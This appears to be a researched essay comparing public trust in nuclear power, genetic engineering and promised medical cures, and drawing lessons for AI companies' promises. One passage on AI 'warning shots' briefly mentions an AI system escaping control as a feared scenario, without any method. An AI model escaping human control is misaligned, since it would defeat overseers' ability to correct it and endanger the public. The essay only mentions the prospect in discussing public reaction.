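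The campaigners' allies may have mattered more. American opponents of nuclear power allied with the larger environmental and anti-weapons movements, and German opponents with the new Green Party. French opponents had no comparable coalition or party. France also had a powerful central government and a state-owned electricity company, which made it easier to carry out a national plan.

The French government also made a different promise, that the country would depend less on oil, and reactors could deliver that. With so few countries to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the promise from that of the political system, so the French case doesn't establish that people reward realistic promises. A country can also accept a technology, in the sense of building a lot of it, without much trust in the people who run it.

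European countries also reacted differently to Chernobyl, and the differences did not match how badly the radiation affected each country. *Shifting public perceptions of nuclear risk* (1988) calls the accident the largest uncontrolled experiment ever conducted in how people perceive and manage risk. Because the experiment was uncontrolled, it can show that national differences matter but can't easily show which ones.

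### Why a useful scan did not make people want a reactor

Nuclear medicine never met the same resistance as nuclear power. In the 1990s, when most Americans opposed new reactors, hospitals routinely used radioactive isotopes for diagnosis and treatment. Slovic argued that people accepted medical radiation partly because they trusted the doctors who managed it, while they did not trust the officials and companies in charge of reactors. A simpler reason is that a patient who agrees to a scan gets most of the benefit and takes most of the risk, while people who live near a reactor take more risk than others who use its electricity.

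Decades of useful nuclear medicine therefore did not make nuclear power popular. Opinion might have been even worse without it, but any goodwill it earned clearly didn't extend far beyond medicine. This is consistent with the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, in which good news about AI and energy hardly changed people's view of AI's effect on humanity. Public opinion of gene technology also differs between medicine and food.

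A benefit of nuclear power itself seems to have done more to improve public opinion. *Changing public attitudes toward nuclear energy* (2018) argues that people think less about the dangers of nuclear energy as they see more of its promise. The recent polls fit this idea. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a survey by an environmental group, finds that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. Support for research on new reactors is at its highest in nine years.

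But mentioning a benefit does not always win majority support. In March 1999, when pollsters asked about nuclear power as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change, 42% were in favour. That was 16 points more than the share who supported building more plants that month, but 55% were still opposed.

### Comparisons with AI

AI executives have compared AI with nuclear weapons more than with power plants. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Eisenhower's proposal. These statements give people a reason to associate AI with the bomb, whereas Eisenhower had tried to get people to associate the atom with something else.

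Writers on AI policy have also used Three Mile Island to think about AI "warning shots", accidents that do visible damage but fall short of catastrophe. They expect the public's reaction to depend less on the amount of damage than on media coverage, earlier discussion of the risk and attitudes to the companies responsible. They think distrust of large technology companies could shape that reaction, as distrust of the nuclear industry did in 1979. They also doubt that people need to understand a technology to fear it, since many feared radiation because it was invisible and mysterious.

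The same writers note several differences between nuclear power and AI. A meltdown is easier to picture than an AI system escaping control, and seems more realistic to most people. American politics has become more partisan, so the two parties might react to an AI accident in opposite ways. The AI industry may also have more political influence than the nuclear industry had. A single accident is also weak evidence for a general rule.

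Polls on what people would accept near their homes offer the most direct comparison between nuclear power and AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly. Gallup's detailed results show that 34% strongly oppose a local nuclear plant. Total opposition to data centres is also higher than opposition to a local nuclear plant in any Gallup poll since 2001.

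Technology companies now want nuclear power for their data centres, and have shown interest in reviving Three Mile Island. Clean electricity may resolve some objections to data centres, but not all. According to ecoAmerica, 82% of Americans think it is important that the government protect nearby communities from pollution, even if data centres use clean energy.

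## Genetic engineering: medicine accepted, food resisted

Genetic engineering is a closer test than nuclear technology of whether goodwill toward medical uses extends to other uses. Nuclear medicine did not make people want nuclear reactors, but a medical scan and a power station have little in common except radioactivity. Drug makers and seed companies, by contrast, use much the same laboratory technique, and pollsters asked the same people about both uses.

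### From a moratorium to insulin

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA. A bacterium with a human gene can make the human protein, and it passes the gene on whenever it divides.

The scientists who used the method were among the first to worry about it. The bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and some feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated danger, but not to do a few kinds of experiment.

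The researchers lost time and perhaps discoveries through this restraint, so it was better evidence of integrity than a promise would have been. They still faced a public dispute. In the summer of 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, invoked Frankenstein, and the city council halted the riskier work and appointed a board of residents, who questioned scientists on both sides for months. In early 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under somewhat stricter rules than the federal ones, and the council agreed. Scientists had talked about medical benefits during the dispute, but the conditions that settled it concerned safety.

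The first medical product arrived quickly. In 1978 scientists working with Genentech, a young Californian company, got bacteria to make human insulin. Until then, people with diabetes had injected insulin from pigs and cattle. In October 1982 American regulators approved the new version, which Eli Lilly sold. It worked and met little public resistance, though it did not cure diabetes. Gene therapy and the Human Genome Project later inspired much grander promises.

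Genetically modified (GM) crops reached the market in the mid-1990s. The most important were soya beans that survive a weedkiller and maize that makes its own insecticide. By then, patients had been using insulin made by genetically modified bacteria for more than a decade. If a medical success makes people comfortable with a technology in general, Europeans should have been fairly relaxed about the crops.

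### What Europeans supported and opposed

*Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) describes the 1999 round of the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. In it, 16,082 people judged whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging.

Four yes-or-no answers can combine in sixteen ways, but only three combinations were common. Supporters considered a use useful, safe, moral and worth encouraging. Opponents gave the opposite answer to all four questions. A third group thought the use was risky but supported it anyway, because they found it useful and morally acceptable. The table covers five of the uses and leaves out everyone whose answers fitted none of these patterns.

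| Use of biotechnology | Support, 1996 | Support, 1999 | Support despite seeing a risk, 1999 | Opposition, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests for inherited diseases | 94% | 92% | 41% | 8% |
| Medicines from bacteria with human genes | 91% | 87% | 47% | 13% |
| Bacteria that clean up oil and chemicals | no figure | 86% | 45% | 15% |
| Crops that resist insects | 79% | 67% | 33% | 34% |
| Food | 61% | 47% | 25% | 53% |

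The question on medicines gave insulin as its example, so these people were judging a product that doctors had prescribed for years.

Whether people saw a risk in a use poorly predicted whether they supported it. More people supported the medicines while seeing a risk (47%) than while seeing none (40%). Usefulness and moral acceptability predicted support much better, since both groups of supporters considered a use useful and morally acceptable, and opponents considered it neither. Gaskell calls usefulness a precondition for support and the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods. But the survey can't show whether people judged usefulness before they decided what to support. Someone who dislikes GM food for another reason may call it useless because of that dislike, as the affect heuristic predicts.

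Some people supported GM food despite moral worries about it. Half of its supporters agreed that it threatens the natural order, compared with 90% of its opponents.

The table makes Europeans look more decided than they were. Of everyone interviewed in 1999, 24% were opponents of GM food, 21% were supporters of either kind, and 55% fitted none of the three patterns. Among people who fitted a pattern, opposition ranged from 25% in the Netherlands to 81% in Greece, where campaigners had helped bring about supermarket boycotts.

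The wording of the survey questions probably widened the gap in support between medicine and food. The examples of benefits from GM food were more protein, a longer shelf life and a different taste, which are hard to compare with a drug that keeps people with diabetes alive. But respondents did not support every medical use. On average, they opposed cloning sheep to get medicines from their milk, although they moderately supported cloning human cells to replace a patient's diseased ones. Gaskell suggests that people may object more to copying a whole animal than to copying a few cells.

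The pattern held in 2005, 23 years after regulators approved the insulin. A Eurobarometer survey of 25,000 people that year found that support for medical biotechnology had risen since 2002. Even embryonic stem cell research had 59% support. According to The Scientist's *More Europeans back biotech*, respondents still widely saw GM food as useless, immoral and risky.

Distrust of genetically modified food may have spread to medicine more easily than goodwill toward medicine spread to food. A news story republished by IATP, an American farm-policy group, reports that the share of Europeans who expected biotechnology to improve their lives fell from 47% to 41% between 1996 and 1999. Support for medical uses fell too, which the story links to the controversy over food. In Gaskell's figures, the share who supported the medicines and saw no risk in them dropped from 48% to 40%. The cloning of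 Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997, also alarmed people and may have contributed to the decline. Gaskell writes that within three days, coverage had moved from sheep to eugenics and designer babies.

### Trust in the people behind the technology

Most shoppers can't evaluate a safety study of GM maize, so they have to rely on what they think of the people responsible for the maize. Siegrist (2000) turned this idea into a model in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*. In this model, people who trust the institutions that use gene technology see more benefit and less risk in it. These two judgements determine whether they accept the technology, so trust affects acceptance only indirectly.

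If the model is right, a company that earns trust should win acceptance more easily. But acceptance could also affect trust. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) concludes that people's attitudes to GM food affected how much they trusted sources of information about it. People who disliked the food were more suspicious of the motives of anyone who defended it.

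Both accounts are probably partly true, since people with no opinion on GM food have to base their first one on something. But if attitudes mostly come first, a disliked industry can't fix its problem by telling people about benefits, because they will judge the industry by its message. Teaching them more science wouldn't have helped much either. *The “trust gap” hypothesis* (2003), which compares European and American surveys, reports only weak links between people's knowledge or education and their support for biotechnology.

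Europeans doubted their governments as well as the companies. *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (1997) describes a widespread lack of trust in public authorities' ability to deal with people's concerns. Gaskell thinks governments made this worse by both promoting and regulating biotechnology, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with nuclear power.

According to Nanowerk, a technology news site, the 2010 Eurobarometer report found that the 1990s crisis of confidence in technology and regulation was no longer dominant, but entrenched views about GM food were still evident. Distrust of regulators may have helped create opposition to GM food, but it can't fully explain why that opposition lasted.

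### Monsanto promises to feed the hungry

In June 1998 Monsanto, an American company that sold GM seeds, began a £1 million advertising campaign in British newspapers. The campaign is the nearest historical case to an AI developer's promise to cure disease, because the company told a wary public that the technology it sold would meet one of humanity's greatest needs.

Monbiot (1999), in *Monsanto*, quotes the boldest of the advertisements: "Worrying about starving future generations won't feed them. Food biotechnology will." Monbiot, a critic of the company, reports that its advertising agency had warned it against using this argument. The warning fits Gaskell's research, in which many people in rich countries, with plenty of food, saw no need for GM crops and did not find the argument about feeding the world very credible.

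Other advertisements made claims about pesticides and the environment. In one, Monsanto called food biotechnology "a matter of opinions" and told readers they should hear all of them. Spinwatch's *Selling a Revolution*, a hostile account, complains that the company nevertheless presented its own claims as accepted fact.

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority decided that Monsanto was entitled to its opinions but that some of the claims in its advertising campaign were misleading. The regulator's *Annual Report 1999* lists the campaign as the seventh most complained-about of the year, with 81 complaints.

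Monsanto (1999) apologised and explained the four complaints that the regulator had upheld. Two were about advertisements that may have implied that over 20 countries, including Britain, had approved its GM potatoes and tomatoes, when that was the number that had approved at least one of its products. Monsanto had also claimed 20 years of safety testing but could prove only 16. The Independent's *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim* explains that before 1983 the company had been developing its techniques, not studying their effects on people or the environment. The fourth complaint was that Monsanto had quoted academics accurately but without making clear that other experts disagreed with them.

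None of the four concerned feeding the hungry. Monsanto got into trouble for exaggerating its past, because the regulator could check claims such as how long it had been testing its crops. Its biggest promise was that biotechnology would feed future generations, which nobody could check in 1998. The same may happen to AI companies, and they would be wise to be especially careful with claims about what they have already done.

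### What turned the British against GM food

Monsanto had hired the American firm Greenberg Research to track British opinion, and somebody leaked the results to Greenpeace in November 1998. According to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, the share of people who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998. FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives the earlier figure as 35%, but opposition rose either way. The pollsters wrote that they kept thinking public opinion had reached its low point, but it kept falling.

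Many people blamed the advertisements. Democracy Now!'s *Monsanto's Seeds of Discord* (1999), for example, described the company's public relations campaign as having backfired. In the leaked polling, however, the share of people with negative feelings about the term "genetic modification" had already risen from 36% in October 1997 to 44% in May 1998, just before the first advertisement. By September it was 50%.

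Negative feelings therefore rose by about 1.1 points a month before the campaign and 1.5 points a month around and after it. If the earlier trend had continued, September's figure would have been between 48% and 49%. That leaves one or two points to be explained by the advertisements and everything else that happened that summer, and a difference that small could easily be chance in an ordinary poll. The campaign clearly failed to stop negative feelings from rising, but there is little sign that it caused much of the rise.

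Even the extra point or two may have had another cause. In early June, just as the campaign began, Prince Charles publicly attacked genetic engineering, and criticism from the heir to the throne put the advertisements at a disadvantage. Monbiot (1998) wrote in *Counter Spun* that almost every news outlet in Britain was now taking the threats seriously.

The campaign may even have worked on some of its intended audience. Monsanto had aimed it at the "upper socio-economic segment" of society, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. The pollsters found growing support among members of Parliament, civil servants and the social elite, but they partly credited Monsanto's efforts with retailers, so the advertisements may not have been responsible. A promise can win over influential people while the wider public turns away, and a company that listens mostly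 to influential people might not notice.

The pollsters pointed to mad cow disease, or BSE. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The pollsters wrote that more than a year after the crisis, people had not regained their faith in the food safety system. In Monsanto's earlier focus groups, telling people that British food safety agencies had approved a seed reduced support for the company's products.

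BSE can't be the whole explanation, though. Britain was at the centre of the crisis, but in Gaskell's figures opposition there was 53%, against 65% in Denmark, 70% in Austria and 81% in Greece. In an earlier survey reported by Patel in Times Higher Education, the British were among the Europeans most willing to buy GM fruit if it tasted better. They turned against the technology so quickly after that that the cause must have been something other than a deep-seated dislike of it.

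One likely reason is that shoppers had no choice. In the autumn of 1996, American exporters shipped GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, which is used in a wide range of processed foods. Retailers were furious, and one told Monsanto's pollsters that the message to the public had been "Here it is, lump it." Meanwhile, British supermarkets were selling a tomato purée labelled as GM that cost less than the ordinary kind, and it sold well for a couple of years. This suggests that many shoppers objected more to the lack of choice than to eating GM food.

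Press coverage of GM food surged later, peaking in mid-February 1999 according to POST's *Science in the Media*, a summary of research for the British Parliament. The surge began with a letter from 22 scientists supporting Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who believed that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Several newspapers campaigned against GM food instead of just reporting on it. On the two days when the story broke, political journalists wrote 45% of the news articles in the papers studied, and science journalists wrote none.

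POST lists BSE, the mixed soya, a broad coalition of critics, sympathetic celebrities and competition for readers among the reasons for the newspapers' campaigns, but not Monsanto's advertisements. Neither the storm nor the regulator's ruling of August 1999 can have caused the fall in the leaked polling, which ended five months before the storm. However, GMWatch's *Monsanto's shameful record of false advertising*, which reproduces an *Observer* report on a leaked draft of the ruling, shows that news of it was already embarrassing the company in February.

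In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, appeared by satellite at a Greenpeace conference in London, where Greenpeace's British director accused the company of "bullying" the public, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Genetically Modified Food Debate*. Shapiro conceded that Monsanto had probably irritated and antagonised more people than it had persuaded. He may have been right, but the polling suggests that the company did most of this damage before it started advertising, when it put its soya on the market without winning over shoppers or retailers.

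### Golden Rice

Defenders of GM food could reasonably reply that the first GM products did little for the people who ate them. Verakis defended Monsanto this way in *Right of Reply*, writing that the crops already benefited farmers and would directly benefit consumers in the future. Golden Rice was supposed to be an early example of a crop that directly benefited consumers.

The scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced golden rice in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which turns the grain yellow and which the body converts into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children, mostly in poor countries. The inventors also arranged for poor farmers to grow the rice without paying licence fees, so they had unusually good grounds for saying they meant well.

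The biotechnology industry soon used Golden Rice to defend GM crops in general. Gordon Conway, whose Rockefeller Foundation had helped fund the research, complained in 2001 that its use in public relations had gone too far, because the rice was still only a research product. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that opponents ridiculed it, and a much richer version did not appear until 2005. Developers then had to breed the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. Campaigners added to the delay, but how much is disputed.

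In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already cleared it, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*. ISAAA promotes GM crops, but these approvals are public record.

In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit to grow Golden Rice, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the rice's effects, as Bautista reported in the *Inquirer*. Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, had brought the case. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the Philippine version, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. On 1 December 2025 the US Department of Agriculture said the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically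 engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Golden Rice has helped very few children in the 26 years since it was announced.

Researchers at Mapúa University surveyed 333 adults and found that people were most willing to eat Golden Rice if they had reliable information and expected to find it in shops, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026). The sample is small. Still, a few determined groups can stop a product that many people might accept, so a court ruling is little evidence of what most Filipinos think.

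The intended health benefits of GM crops have not won over those groups. In April 2026 the Philippines approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc to reduce anaemia and stunted growth in children (described in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II*, 2026). By June, Masipag was warning of weak safeguards and threats to farmers' livelihoods (Davao Today, *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, 2026).

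### Why the goodwill stayed with medicine

The European surveys are about the closest thing we have to a historical test of whether a medical success makes people accept a technology's other uses. In 1996, 91% of people with a clear pattern of opinion supported GM medicines. Over the next three years, opposition to GM food among such people rose from 39% to 53%. Support for medicine may have kept opposition from rising further, but it did not prevent the increase.

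The surveys are a weaker test of whether goodwill spreads to a company, because Genentech and Eli Lilly made the insulin while Monsanto made the seeds. Monsanto also owned a drug company, Searle, and advertised itself under the slogan "Food, Health, Hope", but few British shoppers probably knew about its medicines.

AI differs from gene technology because the same company, and often the same model, may help to design a drug, write a student's essay and replace an office worker. A patient cured by a drug from Anthropic would know which company to thank, so goodwill might spread further than it did from insulin to genetically modified food. But people who lost their jobs to the same model could also blame the company for that.

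### Why Americans ate it anyway

GM food spread through the United States with little early protest. By 1999 most major supermarkets sold it, and American farmers had planted millions of acres of GM crops. Gaskell points out that Americans had settled their rules on biotechnology before the crops arrived, while Europeans were still arguing about theirs. Americans also had no mad cow crisis of their own at the time.

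*Public Opinion of Agbiotech in the US and UK* found that press coverage became more negative in Britain's *Daily Telegraph* between 1995 and 1998 but did not change significantly in two American newspapers. POST did not count the *Telegraph* among the campaigning newspapers, so coverage in the rest of the British press was probably more negative.

Most packages did not mention GM ingredients, so Americans could eat them for years without deciding to, and buying them did not necessarily mean approval. Gaskell noticed that the European row over GM food was already making Americans more uneasy, and that some manufacturers had switched to non-GM ingredients for baby food. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2019 and 2020, after Americans had been eating GM food for more than 20 years, more of them considered it unsafe to eat than safe.

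This is acceptance without much trust, which suits a company well enough as long as nothing goes wrong. *Seeds, food and trade wars*, a review of polls on both sides of the Atlantic, finds some differences in opinion but suggests that they did not lead directly to the trade dispute over GM food and that interest groups intensified it. Americans and Europeans may have differed less in their opinions of GM food than in which groups were organised to fight it and how much choice shoppers had.

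### Gene editing

Newer methods such as CRISPR let scientists change an organism's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. Opinion on gene editing again depends heavily on its purpose. In the same 2019–20 research, Pew found that a median of 70% across 20 countries and territories considered it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. Only 14% approved of doing so to make a baby more intelligent.

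Yet when Pew asked about scientific research on gene editing in general, a median of 63% called it a misuse of technology. Many people must therefore have approved of the cure but disapproved of the research that would make it possible. They may have pictured different things, since a general question about gene editing can bring designer babies to mind. About a year later, Pew asked Americans about editing babies' genes to greatly reduce their *risk* of serious disease. Thirty percent thought it would be a good idea for society, 30% thought it would be a bad idea, and 39% weren't sure.

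These polls predate the first approved CRISPR treatment, a sickle-cell therapy that British and American regulators cleared in late 2023. The therapy has transformed some patients' lives, but if insulin is any guide, it will do little to make other people want gene-edited food.

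## Earlier promises of cures, kept and unkept

People came to accept genetically engineered insulin, but this did not make them comfortable with genetically modified food. The example does not show what happens to trust in the people who promise a cure after the promised date passes or the cure arrives.

Medicine has a long record of promises to cure disease. Most came true late or only in part, but two vaccines arrived much as promised. These cases give a rough test of the popular beliefs that broken promises destroy trust and that, as Amodei claimed in August, a real cure wins it.

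### Promises that came late

The American "war on cancer" began with an advertisement in December 1969, when campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker bought full pages in two newspapers to tell the president, "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". They suggested doing so by the country's 200th birthday, in July 1976. In January 1971 Nixon called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken man to the moon, and that December he signed the National Cancer Act.

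Cancer was not cured by the birthday, and the American death rate from it kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, thanks to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. About 70% of patients now live at least five years after their diagnosis, compared with about half in the mid-1970s. This is real progress, but much slower than the campaigners had hoped. In 2003 the director of the National Cancer Institute set another date, announcing the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015.

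The promise about the human genome was even broader. On 26 June 2000 President Clinton celebrated the first rough draft of the genome at the White House. He said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", and that our grandchildren might know cancer "only as a constellation of stars". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis within about ten years, the first treatments perhaps five years later, and a complete transformation of medicine in 15 to 20 years.

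Collins was roughly right about diagnosis, at least for rare diseases and some cancers, and drugs aimed at particular mutations have helped many patients. But most common diseases turned out to depend on hundreds or thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. More than 25 years later, doctors still treat most people with heart disease or diabetes without looking at their genome.

Gene therapy, which treats a disease by giving the patient's cells a working gene, had its first approved American trial in 1990. Some of its pioneers expected doctors to use it routinely within about 20 years. In 1995 a panel set up by the National Institutes of Health criticized researchers and their sponsors for overselling their results and warned that this could damage confidence in the field.

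In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, died four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar treatment, and the lead scientist had a stake in a company that could have profited. American regulators first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017, for a rare form of blindness.

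Californians voted twice on whether to fund stem cell research. In the first vote, in November 2004, 59% of voters approved $3 billion in bonds. Supporters said the research might cure diseases including cancer, diabetes, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and the actors Michael J. Fox and Christopher Reeve appeared in the campaign's advertisements. The campaign gave no date for a cure, but the plan was to spend the money over about ten years.

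By 2020 the new agency had paid for dozens of clinical trials. One treatment had given working immune systems to children born without them, but there was still no stem cell cure for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's or diabetes. Its supporters then asked voters for another $5.5 billion, and 51% agreed.

The fall in support from 59% in 2004 to 51% in 2020 is one of the few measures of what people did, rather than what they told pollsters, after a promise of cures had fallen short. Disappointment may explain part of the fall, but voters in 2020 were also worried about the state's budget in a pandemic, and the federal limits on embryonic stem cell research that had motivated many supporters in 2004 were mostly gone. A majority still voted to pay, which does not suggest a collapse of trust.

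IBM's Watson for Oncology is the closest case to today's promises, because it also involved a technology company promising that AI would transform cancer care. Gorski (2017), in *IBM’s Watson versus cancer*, recalls that IBM had announced five years earlier that Watson would revolutionise treatment by analysing the thousands of cancer studies published each year. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and then shelved it. In 2017 and 2018 the news site STAT reported that the system had fallen far short of IBM's claims and had sometimes recommended unsafe treatments. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

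Nobody seems to have polled the public about Watson's failure. Most of the disappointed customers were hospitals, and many patients probably never knew that Watson existed. Americans didn't turn against computer companies in general. In Gallup's August 2019 ratings of 25 industries, 61% viewed the computer industry positively, and only restaurants rated higher.

### Confidence in medicine and science

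The best long-run evidence on trust comes from the General Social Survey, which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run since 1972. It asks Americans how much confidence they have in the people running various institutions. The table shows the share with "a great deal" of confidence in medicine before and after five events. The shares are calculated from unweighted counts in *conmedic*, a documentation page for the question, so they can differ by a few points from published figures.

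| Event | Survey before | Survey after |
|---|---|---|
| Target date for conquering cancer, July 1976 | 54% (1976) | 51% (1977) |
| Death of Jesse Gelsinger, September 1999 | 44% (1998) | 44% (2000) |
| Genome announcement, June 2000 | 44% (2000) | 37% (2002) |
| Ten years after the genome announcement, June 2010 | 41% (2010) | 39% (2012) |
| First major report of Watson's failure, September 2017 | 35% (2016) | 35% (2018) |

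With samples of this size, a difference of three points could easily be chance. Only the fall after the genome announcement is clearly larger than that, and disappointment can't explain it, because the treatments Collins promised weren't due until about 2015. Confidence fell even more between 1991 and 1993, from 47% to 39%. No famous cure was due in those years, but the country was arguing fiercely about the cost of health insurance.

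Confidence in medicine fell from 54% in 1973 to 33% in 2022. In 1966, the polling firm Harris had found that 73% of Americans had great confidence in medicine's leaders, so a large part of the decline came before the first deadline in the war on cancer. *Long term, short term* (2025) compares 1967 with 2024 and finds that average confidence fell for every institution on its list except organised labour, including newspapers and banks, which didn't promise to cure cancer. These findings make it harder to blame the decline in medicine on many small disappointments that never show up at a particular date.

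Confidence in the scientific community is even stronger evidence against the theory that broken promises destroy trust. Pew Research Center describes it as among the most stable for the dozen or so institutions in the survey since the mid-1970s, and 44% of Americans reported a great deal of confidence in 2018. Scientists made or encouraged most of the promises about genes and stem cells, so if the theory were right, they should have lost at least as much trust as doctors.

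These surveys are a crude measure, though. Someone with Parkinson's disease who believed the stem cell advertisements might feel bitterly let down without changing a national average. Confidence in science might also have risen if scientists had promised less. The surveys can still rule out a large and lasting loss of general trust after each missed date. The worked example on delivery predicted much the same result for listeners who had not taken the date literally.

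### What researchers have measured about hype

Scholars have warned for decades that medical hype will make the public lose trust in science. Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian professor of health law and one of the best known of these scholars, has spent much of his career documenting exaggeration. In 2004 Tania Bubela and Caulfield compared 627 newspaper articles on genetics with the scientific papers they described. They judged 11% of the articles moderately or highly exaggerated and another 26% slightly exaggerated. Kalina Kamenova and Caulfield later studied news about stem cells and found that in 69% of the articles that gave a timeline for treatments, it was five to ten years or sooner.

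These studies measure how much hype there is, but not how it affects trust. *Hype and Public Trust in Science* (Master and Resnik, 2013) found very little evidence that hype reduces trust. Many scholars claimed that hyping biotechnology would do so once expectations went unmet, but hardly anyone had tested this. The paper called for experiments and surveys that could test whether hype causes a loss of trust, and for more careful claims in the meantime.

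A guide from the US Office of Research Integrity warns of "a real risk of further erosion in the public’s trust in science" if promised findings fall short, and cites Master and Resnik's paper as its source. The warning may be right, but the paper's main point was that nobody had shown that unmet promises erode trust.

Other warnings also rest on little evidence. *Conveying Discovery to a Broad Audience* (Knoll, 2016) says that undelivered promises, such as a cure for cancer, are one of many reasons why the public doesn't trust scientists, though by most measures the public does trust them. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) reviewed several organisations' surveys and found confidence in science high compared with confidence in other American institutions. In Britain, Research Professional News' *Exaggerated claims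 risk ruining public trust in medical research* reported a survey of 2,000 people in which 37% trusted evidence from medical research, while 65% trusted medical advice from friends and family. The report behind the article suggested that exaggerated press releases were partly to blame. A single survey can't show that, and people may have found their friends easier to understand.

Deciding what counts as hype takes some judgement. *Understanding the Problem of Hype*, a philosophical paper, defines it as exaggerating the positive side of science in ways that undermine the goals of communication in a particular context. By that definition, an optimistic forecast could be fair in a grant application but hype when given to patients in a cancer ward.

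The few experiments partly support both optimists and sceptics. *The hype effect* assigned 622 Americans to watch one of ten news videos about AI in finance or self-driving cars, with varying amounts of hype. The hype had little direct effect on how credible participants found scientists. Those who felt more anxious afterwards gave every source lower ratings, so frightening exaggeration may do more damage than hopeful exaggeration. But none of the videos was about medicine, and the study was too short for participants to see a promise fail.

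The other experiment is about real achievements and fits Amodei's view better. In *Trusting but forgetting impressive science* (Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier, 2025), 99 British participants read one impressive text and one ordinary text about archaeology or the study of insects. One impressive fact was that archaeologists can tell from ancient teeth when someone was weaned. On five-point scales, participants rated the scientists' competence 0.50 points higher after the impressive text than after the ordinary one, and their trust in the field 0.32 points higher. In a second experiment, readers kept their good impression even though they had forgotten much of what had impressed them.

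A cure for Alzheimer's would surely be more impressive than the discovery of a tooth, but few people suspect archaeologists of wanting to sell them something or take their jobs. Participants in the experiment were also asked whether they trusted the field more than before, which may have prompted some of them to agree. The effect was larger for competence than for trust, as one would expect if a discovery is mostly evidence of ability.

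*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found that exaggerated press releases did not get more news coverage than others, and that caveats did not seem to reduce coverage. An AI company with a real medical result could probably describe it modestly and still make the news.

### Polio, 1955

The polio vaccine is the best example of a promise that was kept, and it made its developer, Jonas Salk, a hero. Polio paralysed thousands of American children a year, and a charity now called the March of Dimes had spent years collecting small donations to defeat it. In 1954 about 1.8 million children took part in a trial of Salk's vaccine. On 12 April 1955 the trial's director announced that the vaccine was safe and effective, and people rang church bells to celebrate.

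Within weeks, children given vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories in California, began to develop polio. Some batches contained live virus, which caused about 40,000 mostly mild infections, some 200 cases of paralysis and ten deaths. These figures include people who caught the virus from vaccinated children. The government suspended the whole programme in May, tightened its tests and restarted a few weeks later. The secretary of health left office that July amid criticism.

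Parents kept bringing their children for vaccination after the Cutter incident, and polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. By Slovic's reasoning, the incident should have severely damaged trust, because it was sudden and definite and its victims were children. Perhaps parents were more afraid of polio than of the vaccine. The government had also stopped the programme openly and quickly, much like the managers in Eiser and White's experiment who shut down their plant.

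There is little polling from the time. In 1954 Gallup asked people who had heard of the polio vaccine whether they would like to take it, and 60% said yes and 31% no, so even this celebrated vaccine had many doubters at first. The 73% who had great confidence in medicine's leaders in 1966 may have been thinking partly of polio, but also of antibiotics and heart surgery. Americans also trusted most institutions in those years. In 1958, 73% trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time or always, and trust in it hasn't come near that level in decades. The vaccine may therefore have benefited from existing public trust as much as it added to it.

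### Covid-19, 2020

The Covid-19 vaccines are the more important test, because they are recent and pollsters followed public opinion closely. In May 2020 the Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to have a vaccine available by January 2021. Pfizer and BioNTech reported success in November, and American regulators authorised their vaccine on 11 December, ahead of the target. New vaccines had usually taken many years to develop. The Covid-19 vaccines saved millions of lives.

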